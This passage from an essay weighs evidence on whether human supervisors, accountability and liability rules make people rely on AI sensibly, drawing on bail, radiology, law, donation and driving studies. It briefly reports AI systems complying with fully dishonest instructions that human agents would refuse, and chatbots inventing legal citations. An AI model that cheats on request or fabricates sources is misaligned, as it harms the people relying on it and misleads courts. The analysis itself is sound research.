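The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found a consistent advantage in relatively simple judgments, but not in more complex ones that require considering the clues together. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a study of forecasters, people who answered for both process and outcome were more accurate than those who answered only for process, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for outcome. It may therefore be best for someone supervising a machine to answer for both process and outcome.

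### Judges and the cover of a recommendation

American judges setting bail answer mostly for releasing people who then commit crimes, because those mistakes are public. When a judge jails someone who would have behaved well if released, nobody finds out that it was a mistake.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied how Kentucky judges responded to a recommendation they could partly blame if a decision turned out badly. The judges already had access to an algorithm's rating of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The algorithm's risk calculation did not change, and high-risk defendants got no recommendation, so Albright used them as a comparison. The data cover about 131,000 cases.

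Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50%. Some of this rise may have come from the ratings, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had previously used them in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30 to 40% rise in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, although the rating added no information that judges didn't already have.

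In Albright's model, the judge weighs blame against the cost of jailing someone. Let m be the chance of misconduct after a lenient decision, C the resulting blame, j the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D the cost the judge attaches to that. The judge is lenient when

m × C < j × D.

Suppose m is 10%, C is 100, j is 50% and D is 12. The judge's expected loss is then 10 from leniency and 6 from money bail, so the judge demands money. If the recommendation halves the blame, the expected loss from leniency falls to 5, and the judge lets the defendant go without having learned anything new about them.

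The model fits the results, but Albright didn't measure whether judges feared blame. Judges may have taken the recommendation to show how lenient the legislature wanted them to be, and followed it out of duty. They also had to give a reason for departing from it, though "flight risk" was enough. The algorithm was only a checklist of 12 questions. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that some of the blame for a lenient choice may have moved to the legislature, so judges may have been relying on elected politicians, more than on a machine, to take the blame.

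Many judges did not follow the recommendation of leniency, even though it gave them some protection from blame. About 90% of defendants were rated low or moderate risk, and before the law about a third received lenient bail. That share rose by 50%, to about half, so judges still demanded money from roughly half of the people for whom the law recommended leniency. This helps explain why a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. The brief also found very large differences between judges in how closely they followed the recommendations.

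Algorithmic recommendations can also push judges towards harshness. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but soon afterwards they returned to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the public gained little from the extra detention. Judges who want to look tough might detain more people even without an algorithm, but the result is still a reason not to assume that closer scrutiny makes people use algorithms better.

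### Doctors who fear overruling an algorithm

Clinicians can feel the same pressure. Albright quotes a school therapist who imagined having to justify releasing someone an algorithm had rated high-risk: "you're just going to let them go?" One remark is little evidence of how often this pressure changes a decision. The experiments with jurors show that radiologists have a motive to agree with an AI, but not how many act on it.

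A doctor could also respond by refusing to use AI, so that there is no record of a warning they ignored. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, about 56% of jurors sided with the patient. With AI, the share was 75% when the AI had found the bleed and 50% when it hadn't. If an AI found 80% of the bleeds a radiologist misses, and the radiologist ignored every warning, the average share would be 70%, so avoiding the AI would reduce the blame.

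But a radiologist who acts on the AI's warnings will miss fewer bleeds. If they act on half of its correct warnings, they will still miss 60 of every 100 bleeds they would have missed alone, and the total blame falls by more than a quarter. On these figures, refusing the AI reduces blame only for a radiologist who would ignore more than about three-quarters of its correct warnings. This leaves out false alarms, which could still give a busy radiologist a good reason not to use the AI.

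### Lawyers who cite invented cases

The strongest evidence that personal liability isn't enough to make people check an AI's work comes from lawyers. They keep filing citations that a chatbot made up, even though they sign the filings and a judge who finds an invented citation can fine them or refer them for discipline. Looking up a citation is also much easier than diagnosing a brain bleed.

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations, listed 1,455 cases by May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill.

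Lawyers can face serious consequences for relying on AI. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony. The lawyer paid the fine, but the client's appeal was also at stake. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined the lawyer and referred them to the state bar.

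A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case in which a lawyer had filed false AI citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

Publicity doesn't seem to have stopped this. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) says it was naive to expect the first famous case, two years earlier, to "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake.

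A small fine may not make checking worthwhile for a lawyer who thinks only about money. Suppose checking a filing takes two hours at $300 an hour, 5% of unchecked filings contain an invented case, and someone notices half of these. With a $3,000 fine, skipping the check costs $75 on average and saves $600. With a $39,000 order, it costs $975, so checking pays. If one in 20 of the lawyers caught also lost a career worth $1 million, skipping the check would cost another $1,250 on average.

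These calculations only help a lawyer who has a realistic idea of the risk. Someone who thinks that one filing in 1,000 contains an invented case will put the expected cost of the $39,000 order at about $20. Lawyers may be especially likely to underestimate the risk with specialist legal research tools, which look up real documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer can't safely assume this.

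Lawyers on a team may also leave citations unchecked because each assumes that another has checked them. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

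However, the database can't show how often lawyers fail to check. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court found that a party had relied on hallucinated content, and some of those parties were representing themselves. Even if every American case involved a different lawyer, those lawyers would be fewer than one in 800 of the country's 1.3 million or so. Many others may use AI every day and check everything, perhaps because they fear sanctions, and some may have filed invented cases that nobody noticed.

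The count could also rise even if lawyers were becoming more careful. If five times as many filings involved AI and the share of those with invented citations fell by half, the number of bad filings would still be two and a half times as high. Courts and opponents may also be checking citations more closely. A better test would be to check every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after a local court's first heavy sanction, and compare the results with those from a similar court that had imposed none.

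The cases show that the threat of punishment doesn't make every professional check, even when checking is easy, though it may still have some effect. A sanction usually comes months after the mistake, whereas skipping the check saves time right before a deadline.

### Handing a moral choice to an AI

Judges and lawyers formally keep the decision themselves. Some people would rather delegate it, and *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested whether an AI makes delegating more attractive. In two experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 5,639 people faced a choice between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect a child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both donations could save lives, and neither was obviously the right choice.

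Participants could decide themselves or delegate without learning the result. Some could delegate to an AI, and others to another participant chosen at random. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one in ten participants. In the second experiment, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, some people faced only a hypothetical choice.

| Participants and type of choice | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a person |
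|---|---|---|
| Students, real donations | 17.0% | 6.75% |
| General public, real donations | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| General public, hypothetical donations | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to an AI and less willing to delegate to another person. The gap between the two delegation rates was about 14 percentage points when the donation was real and 5 when it was hypothetical. People were also more likely to delegate if they found the choice hard. In the second experiment, 41% of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 17% of those who called it very easy.

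People who delegated the decision rated their own responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and another 0.24 points lower if they delegated to an AI. Delegating may have made them feel less responsible, or people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose whether to delegate.

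The students' explanations suggest that more of them delegated to the AI than to a person because they expected a better decision, rather than to escape responsibility. The published percentages imply that 68 students delegated to the AI and 27 to a random stranger. Thirteen of those who delegated to the AI and 12 of those who delegated to the stranger said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Thirty of those who delegated to the AI expected a better decision, compared with one of those who delegated to the stranger.

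Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is often a convenient excuse. In the second experiment, people who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to another person rated the AI at 2.47 in both cases. It is hard to see why a real donation would make the AI seem more capable if the ratings were sincere. The difference is small, though, and participants rated the AI after deciding, so some may have been defending a choice they had already made.

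The researchers had trained the AI on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. It therefore imitated people much like the human delegates, but participants didn't know this.

Delegation can also make dishonesty easier. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues studied tasks in which people could earn more by cheating. People asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a broad goal, or examples to learn from, than when they had to specify exactly what to do. When they wrote instructions, they didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A vague goal lets people avoid admitting what they want, and using a machine removes a human agent who might refuse.

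### When explanations make people feel less responsible

One remedy might be to show people the reasons for an AI's advice so they can judge it themselves. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* with 200 people who had to say whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw which features of the car had led to the AI's recommendation. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI made errors people could spot.

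Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. Participants reported these attitudes in a survey after the task, so following the AI may have shaped the attitudes as well as been shaped by them. Mistakes about car prices also had no consequences for participants. Still, the result suggests that a written explanation can make people feel that someone else has already justified the answer.

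People can also choose not to read the explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants saw an AI make a decision and could then ask for its reasons. Most were interested, but those who wanted to protect their existing views asked less often, especially when the AI had disagreed with them, which is when a supervisor most needs to know the reasons.

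### Why people both avoid and seek out machines

Differences in the options people had are the simplest explanation for why the donation experiments seem to contradict the finding that people dislike machines making moral decisions. In the donation experiments, most participants kept the decision even when an AI was available. They preferred the AI only when the alternative was another ordinary person. In the Filiz experiments, students chose between an algorithm and a human expert, and could not do the job themselves. Someone could consistently prefer their own judgement to an expert's, an expert's to an AI's, and an AI's to a stranger's.

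People's preferences also depend on their role in the decision. Bigman and Gray asked whether machines should make moral decisions, which people can answer as citizens or potential victims, whereas a participant facing a difficult donation decision may want someone else to make it. Hüholt and Szech describe a study of a fictional layoff in which people deciding on their own behalf were keener to delegate to an AI than people deciding for someone else, while those affected preferred a human decision-maker. A manager's willingness to let an algorithm choose whom to dismiss might therefore not extend to decisions about the manager's own job.

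The donation experiments also involved no accountability in the strict sense, because nobody asked participants to justify their choices. Participants avoided a private feeling of responsibility. If they had needed to explain themselves to the charities, they might have kept the decision, or delegated it to whichever party was easiest to defend. Hüholt and Szech cite earlier studies with conflicting evidence about which party that would be. In one, people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if he or she had delegated to a machine rather than a person. In another, people rewarded a decision-maker less for choosing a machine.

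## Whether requiring a human supervisor works

The lawyers who cited cases invented by a chatbot had a duty to check its work and were free to reject it. When governments worry about a machine's mistakes, they still require a person to supervise it, with the power to override it.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that Burnham wants in a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham was mainly concerned with AI that could soon improve itself without human direction. But according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026),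 Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Nine days earlier, countries at United Nations talks in Geneva had agreed to develop rules within two years for weapons that operate with little or no human oversight. The agreement doesn't settle whether the rules will be legally binding, which around 100 countries wanted and others, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). In earlier discussions, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow meaningful human control (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report*).

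### What Article 14 expects of a supervisor

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Supervisors must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their own possible automation bias.

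The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. However, two people looking at the same convincing lookalike will often make the same mistake. Lawmakers can waive the second check for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match there could lead to an arrest.

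None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules. Until then, one can only ask whether people are able to do what Article 14 requires.

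It expects a supervisor to notice that something is wrong, judge correctly that the machine has made a mistake, have time to act, and dare to overrule it. Let n, j, t and o be the chances of success at each of these steps, given success at the previous ones. The share of errors the supervisor stops is then

d = n × j × t × o.

If a supervisor has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the four steps, they stop only 41% of errors. Making one step perfect raises this to 51%, so a better alarm or a bolder supervisor alone would help only modestly. Real supervisors have failed at different steps. The Uber safety driver in Tempe was looking down and noticed too late. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 knew something was wrong but misjudged what it was.

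A supervisor who knows about automation bias can still fail at any of these steps, for example by clicking "accept" when tired. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names. They argue that the Act puts too much of the responsibility for it on providers, when some of its causes lie in how organisations use a system. A provider can display a warning, but it can't stop a hospital from giving each doctor twice as many scans as they have time to read. The Act separately requires organisations to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, but even a competent doctor needs enough time to read the scans.

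### Human judgment over weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons uses a looser standard. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive to the US armed forces, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like Article 14, it calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

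However, a commander can exercise human judgment without manually controlling a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The commander can decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then select its own targets. This depends more on testing the weapon properly beforehand than on someone noticing an error within seconds. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

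The review isn't required for some operator-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks, such as a volley of missiles. These systems are allowed to fire only at objects, which limits the danger, but the operator may have just seconds to recognise a mistake. Supervision is a questionable reason to skip the review in these cases, because it is weakest when time is short.

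Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for not resolving ambiguities in the 2012 version, including what counts as human judgment. The US government has defended the word "appropriate" as flexible, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations. That is true, but this flexibility also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the standard.

### Ben Green's objection

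Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The paper argues that these policies give false reassurance about faulty or controversial algorithms, because the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight expected of them. An agency, or the company that sold it the algorithm, can answer critics by pointing out that a caseworker has the final say. If something goes wrong, the caseworker can be blamed, as in a moral crumple zone.

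Research on complacency and automation bias gives the first part of this argument considerable support. The second part is harder to test because it depends on what the agency would have done otherwise. If the agency would have bought the algorithm anyway, adding a supervisor may do little good but probably does little harm. But if the promise of a supervisor persuaded the public to accept a bad algorithm, the policy has made things worse.

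Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Green would instead make institutions responsible. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if the case is approved. The Pentagon's senior review resembles the first stage, but officials conduct it themselves.

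*Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, identifies two purposes of human oversight in the literature besides catching errors: giving people someone to hold accountable, and bringing empathy and attention to individual circumstances into decisions. A benefits officer who can't improve on an algorithm's predictions might still learn that an applicant missed an appointment because of a funeral. Accountability is a weaker reason to require a supervisor who can't catch errors, because punishing that person for the machine's mistakes would be unfair and wouldn't prevent further mistakes.

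### What child-welfare staff caught

Supervisors catch some errors, even in serious cases and when nothing indicates a malfunction. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, an algorithm showed staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. It labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

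The fault sometimes made the algorithm use wrong data, such as zeros in place of details from a family's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those wrongly given that label. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Home visits suggest these choices were sensible. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to support for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in this range.

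Staff may not have realised that any score was wrong. Someone who decides mainly from the phone call will often disagree with a mistaken score without suspecting a fault. But they weren't ignoring the algorithm. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before.

The 57% figure also looks worse than it is, for two reasons. The fault often changed scores only slightly, so some of the wrongly labelled cases were probably still worrying, and staff investigated about 45% of all cases anyway.

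The hotline met most of the conditions Article 14 assumes. Staff could look up the original records, had time to do so, and had learned to screen calls before the algorithm existed. They were willing to overrule it, even though they had to ask permission. New staff who have never worked without a score may be worse at supervising the algorithm, as Bainbridge warned about later generations of plant operators.

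### Comparing supervision with the alternatives

Green shows that supervisors are unreliable, but an unreliable supervisor can still be better than none. Staff in Allegheny County did not investigate 43% of the cases that the algorithm wrongly labelled for mandatory investigation. The county would have investigated all of them if the label alone had decided. However, staff also did not investigate just over a third of all cases labelled mandatory, including many labelled correctly, and the study can't show how many of the children in those cases needed help.

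A fair comparison has to count the correct outputs that a supervisor wrongly overrules. Let f be the share of the machine's correct outputs that the supervisor turns into mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, adding the supervisor reduces the number of mistakes only when

p_M × d > (1 − p_M) × f.

For a supervisor who catches half of the machine's errors, the limit on f is as follows.

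| Machine's error rate | Highest share of correct outputs the supervisor can spoil and still help |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6%, or 1 in 18 |
| 2% | 1.0%, or 1 in 98 |
| 0.1% | 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000 |

The better the machine, the easier it is for a supervisor to do more harm than good. A supervisor who wrongly overrules one correct output in 50 could improve a machine that errs 10% of the time but make one that errs 2% of the time worse. Supervisors can wrongly overrule the machine more often and still be useful if doing so causes little harm. For example, stopping a factory robot unnecessarily loses a minute of production, while a colleague could lose a hand if nobody stops it when needed.

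Supervised use of an algorithm can also be compared with not using one. Suppose a caseworker working alone makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and an algorithm makes 50. If the caseworker supervises the algorithm, catches 30% of its errors and never changes a correct output to a wrong one, 35 mistakes remain. The supervisor prevents 15 mistakes, but the agency still makes five more than when the caseworker worked alone. Green can therefore be right that oversight makes a bad purchase look acceptable, even though removing the supervisor would lead to more mistakes.

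### Ways to make supervision work

An agency that had to show evidence for its form of oversight could, for example, ask supervisors for their own answer before they see the machine's. This doesn't stop people deferring. Participants in the simulated drone experiment answered first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. They might have deferred even more if they had heard the robot first, but the experiment didn't test this.

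Deciding first also leaves a record, so an organisation can compare people's first answers with their final ones and see whether changing their minds helped. In the drone experiment, changing their minds made people less accurate.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's result may also make professionals less afraid to disagree with it. Mock jurors were more lenient with a radiologist who had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. But if this first reading adds two minutes per scan, a radiologist with 60 scans a day would need two more hours.

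Forced pauses also take time. The argument for them is that people need a chance to think, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure can increase over-reliance. In the puzzle experiments, people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answers usually failed to find the right one in 30 seconds, but usually succeeded when they had no time limit, a bonus and feedback. The bonus and feedback may explain part of this difference. Removing a deadline also isn't the same as making people wait, because someone who has to wait 20 seconds before accepting an answer may not use that time to think.

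A 20-second pause on each of 300 decisions a day would take 100 minutes. Pausing only on the tenth of cases where the machine is least certain would take 10 minutes and focus attention where it is most useful, as the best bonus scheme did in the photograph experiment. But this would miss errors the machine makes with high confidence. Allegheny County slowed staff down only when they wanted to leave a mandatory case uninvestigated. That makes sense if leaving a child in danger is the worst mistake, but it also makes agreeing with the machine easier than disagreeing. Drivers can't pause to reflect when their car is heading for a pedestrian.

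Planted errors address a different problem, that supervisors of a good machine rarely see it fail. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. The review that Kahn and colleagues cite offers some support for the idea, because it found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate machines.

The puzzle experiment comes closer to a test, because people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers about twice as often when they had a bonus and immediate feedback. But about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, far more than any employer would plant, and the bonus may explain part of the increase.

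A supervisor who reviews 50 outputs a day from a machine that errs once in 1,000 outputs will meet a real error about once every 20 working days. Planting one error a day would add 2% to the supervisor's workload and provide regular practice. It would also let the employer estimate the supervisor's catch rate after 100 days. If the supervisor caught 70 of the 100 planted errors, the true rate would probably be between 61% and 79%. Waiting for 100 real errors would take 2,000 working days, or about nine years, and nobody would know how many the supervisor had missed.

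Planting errors to test a supervisor works only if the errors resemble real ones. A supervisor who learns to recognise clumsy fakes will score well but may still miss subtle real errors. The employer also needs a reliable way to remove every fake the supervisor misses, because an invented dose could otherwise reach a patient.

Cars can use cameras or steering-wheel sensors to monitor whether the supervisor is paying attention. The Tesla drivers in the month-long study learned to stop the car's reminders before they escalated, but that doesn't mean they learned to watch the road. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor that detects a hand, but some owners have done it with sunglasses or doll heads.

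Monitoring means that drivers who were already careful also have to put up with a camera and unnecessary alarms. Locking out persistent offenders may be better targeted. In the Tesla study, one driver accounted for most of the lockouts, so a small number of people may need most of the attention.

Training supervisors about automation bias is the cheapest improvement and the closest to what Article 14 requires. A simple warning doesn't seem to be enough. Participants in the drone experiment knew the robot could be wrong, and three people on the virtual ramp never checked their aid, although the researchers had told them to. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, but the two groups differ in more than their training.

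Among the Volvo drivers, those whose training emphasised the system's limits were at first much less distracted than those whose training emphasised its benefits, but their distraction more than tripled after two weeks. The groups differed in other ways, so the training may not explain the gap. If it does, a warning at the start of the job kept drivers careful for about two weeks, and an employer who relies on one would have to repeat it often.

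## Whether liability rules, certification and training can change how people rely on machines

If a warning keeps drivers careful for only two weeks, perhaps no rule can do much better. A sceptic could put the argument like this:

1. Social habits, such as deferring to a confident adviser, determine how people rely on machines.
2. Rules change people's incentives but not their habits.
3. Therefore, rules can't make people's reliance match a machine's reliability.

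The first premise is too strong, because danger, money and information also affect how people rely on machines. People checked more on a higher virtual ramp, and they rejected more of a chatbot's errors when they had a bonus and feedback. In the drone experiment, people changed only a few more decisions when the machine talked about each choice than when it displayed text. If habits explain only part of people's reliance, rules may still improve the rest.

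The second premise needs testing against particular rules. But even if both premises were true, a law could still reduce accidents by pushing manufacturers to build safer machines, which doesn't require users to change.

### Three aims that can conflict

A rule about AI can aim to increase people's trust, to help them rely on a system only as much as its reliability justifies, or to reduce harm regardless of how people feel. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) warns against treating acceptance as success, because people may accept a bad system, and those who refuse a system may have good reasons.

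Suppose 2,000 patients need a diagnosis. Half can use a good AI service that errs 1% of the time, and the other half can use a bad one that errs 10% of the time. Anyone who declines sees a doctor, who errs 3% of the time. At first, 40% of each group use the AI.

| Policy | Use the good service | Use the bad service | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 40% | 40% | 80 |
| Advertising that raises trust in both services | 70% | 70% | 95 |
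| A label that shows which service is good | 70% | 10% | 53 |
| A safety standard that cuts the bad service's errors to 2% | 40% | 40% | 48 |

Advertising raises trust but makes patients worse off. Overall use stays at 40% with the label, so a survey that only counted AI users would not show its benefit. The safety standard prevents the most errors without changing anyone's behavior. Most patients still choose a doctor who is less accurate than either service.

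### Britain's shield for the person in the driving seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* changes who commits an offence when a self-driving car breaks the law. The Act defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who sits where they could control an authorised car but isn't controlling it because its self-driving feature is on. That person isn't criminally liable for how the car drives. This immunity also covers the result of a danger the car created just before the user took over, unless the user's own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

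The immunity has limits:

- It ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. A user could watch a film, but one who slept through the request would be at risk of prosecution.
- It doesn't cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user could still be guilty of drink-driving.
- It doesn't apply if the user tampers with the car to make it drive itself somewhere it isn't authorised to.
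- In court, the user has to prove that they were a user-in-charge and that the time for taking over hadn't run out.

Under UK law, each authorised self-driving car must have a company responsible for how it drives, according to the law firm SHMA. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for the journey, according to another firm, Taylor Wessing. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the Act's safety standard, which requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision don't qualify for authorisation, so their drivers get no immunity.

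Nobody can yet say how the legal protection in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act affects behaviour. Carrilho reported in *UK Automated Vehicles Act* in September 2026 that the law had not yet been fully implemented.

The immunity covers criminal offences, but victims also need compensation. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, made insurers responsible for compensating them, according to the law firm Shoosmiths. The insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It can refuse to pay for the owner's own injuries if the owner caused the crash by altering the software against the policy's terms, or by failing to install an update they should have known was safety-critical. The owner therefore has a financial reason to maintain the car, but not to watch the road.

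Some carmakers have offered to take responsibility without waiting for such a law. Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. It sold no such cars at the time, so the promise carried little financial risk. Mercedes-Benz later made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that lets drivers look away from the road in certain conditions. Tesla still holds drivers responsible when they use its supervised system.

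### More willing, less careful, or both

In theory, shielding users should make them both more willing to use a self-driving car and less careful in it. How much less careful depends on the car. Let S be the part of the loss that falls on the driver's own body, and F the legal penalty. Under the checking rule, the driver watches the road when d × p_M × (S + F) is more than c. Removing F changes the driver's behaviour only if

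c / [d × (S + F)] < p_M < c / (d × S).

Suppose attention costs the driver 3 euros per trip and prevents half of crashes, and that S and F are 1 million euros each. The shield then changes whether the driver watches only if the car would crash between three and six times per million trips. Drivers of a safer car would stop watching even if they were liable, while drivers of a more dangerous one would watch even with the shield, to protect themselves. This assumes drivers know the crash rate, which they usually don't.

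Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that "no-fault" insurance laws in American states, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause, increased traffic deaths. Later studies have not all found the same. Even with less liability, drivers have a reason to be careful because they could be hurt in a crash, whereas a doctor who approves an AI's prescription doesn't face that risk.

Shifting liability to a company can make it more careful. Suppose a manufacturer's cars make 10 million trips a year and have two serious crashes per million trips, each costing 5 million euros. Halving the crash rate would save 50 million euros a year, so a manufacturer that is liable for the crashes should be willing to spend up to that much on better software. A driver who is liable can't improve the software and can only watch the road, which many people do badly. Moving liability to the manufacturer may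 therefore make the roads safer even if drivers become less attentive, provided the car rarely needs a supervisor, but it could cause deaths if the car does need one.

### When software counts as a product

The European Union has revised its product liability rules for similar reasons. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and AI system developers as manufacturers. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to the legal information service DataGuidance, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

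Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it, so the directive can allow for people's habits without having to change them. For example, a carmaker that knows drivers stop paying attention after a few weeks would find it harder to argue that its car is safe as long as everyone follows the manual.

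The directive also helps claimants who can't inspect the software. Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. In the Tesla trial in Miami, internal company material helped jurors consider Tesla's responsibility as well as the driver's, and these rules should make such material easier to get in Europe.

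However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a lawyer fined for citing cases that a chatbot invented couldn't use it to recover the money.

The directive also may not cover wrong answers from chatbots. It excludes information, so an e-book that gives the wrong dose of a medicine isn't a defective product. Courts will probably have to decide how to classify a chatbot that gives the same wrong dose, because the software is a product but its answer looks like information.

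One of the directive's stated purposes is to encourage people to adopt new technologies, including AI. It could do so if people feel safer knowing they would be compensated for an injury. But most consumers don't read liability directives, and compensation is a poor reason to trust a machine that could kill them. The directive is more likely to prevent harm by changing how manufacturers behave.

### An AI that renews prescriptions

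In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions, under a programme that lets the state suspend certain rules for companies testing new technology. Patients pay $4, prove their identity, show their current prescription and answer questions about their health. The AI can then renew any of about 190 medicines. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI itself (Fortune, 2026).

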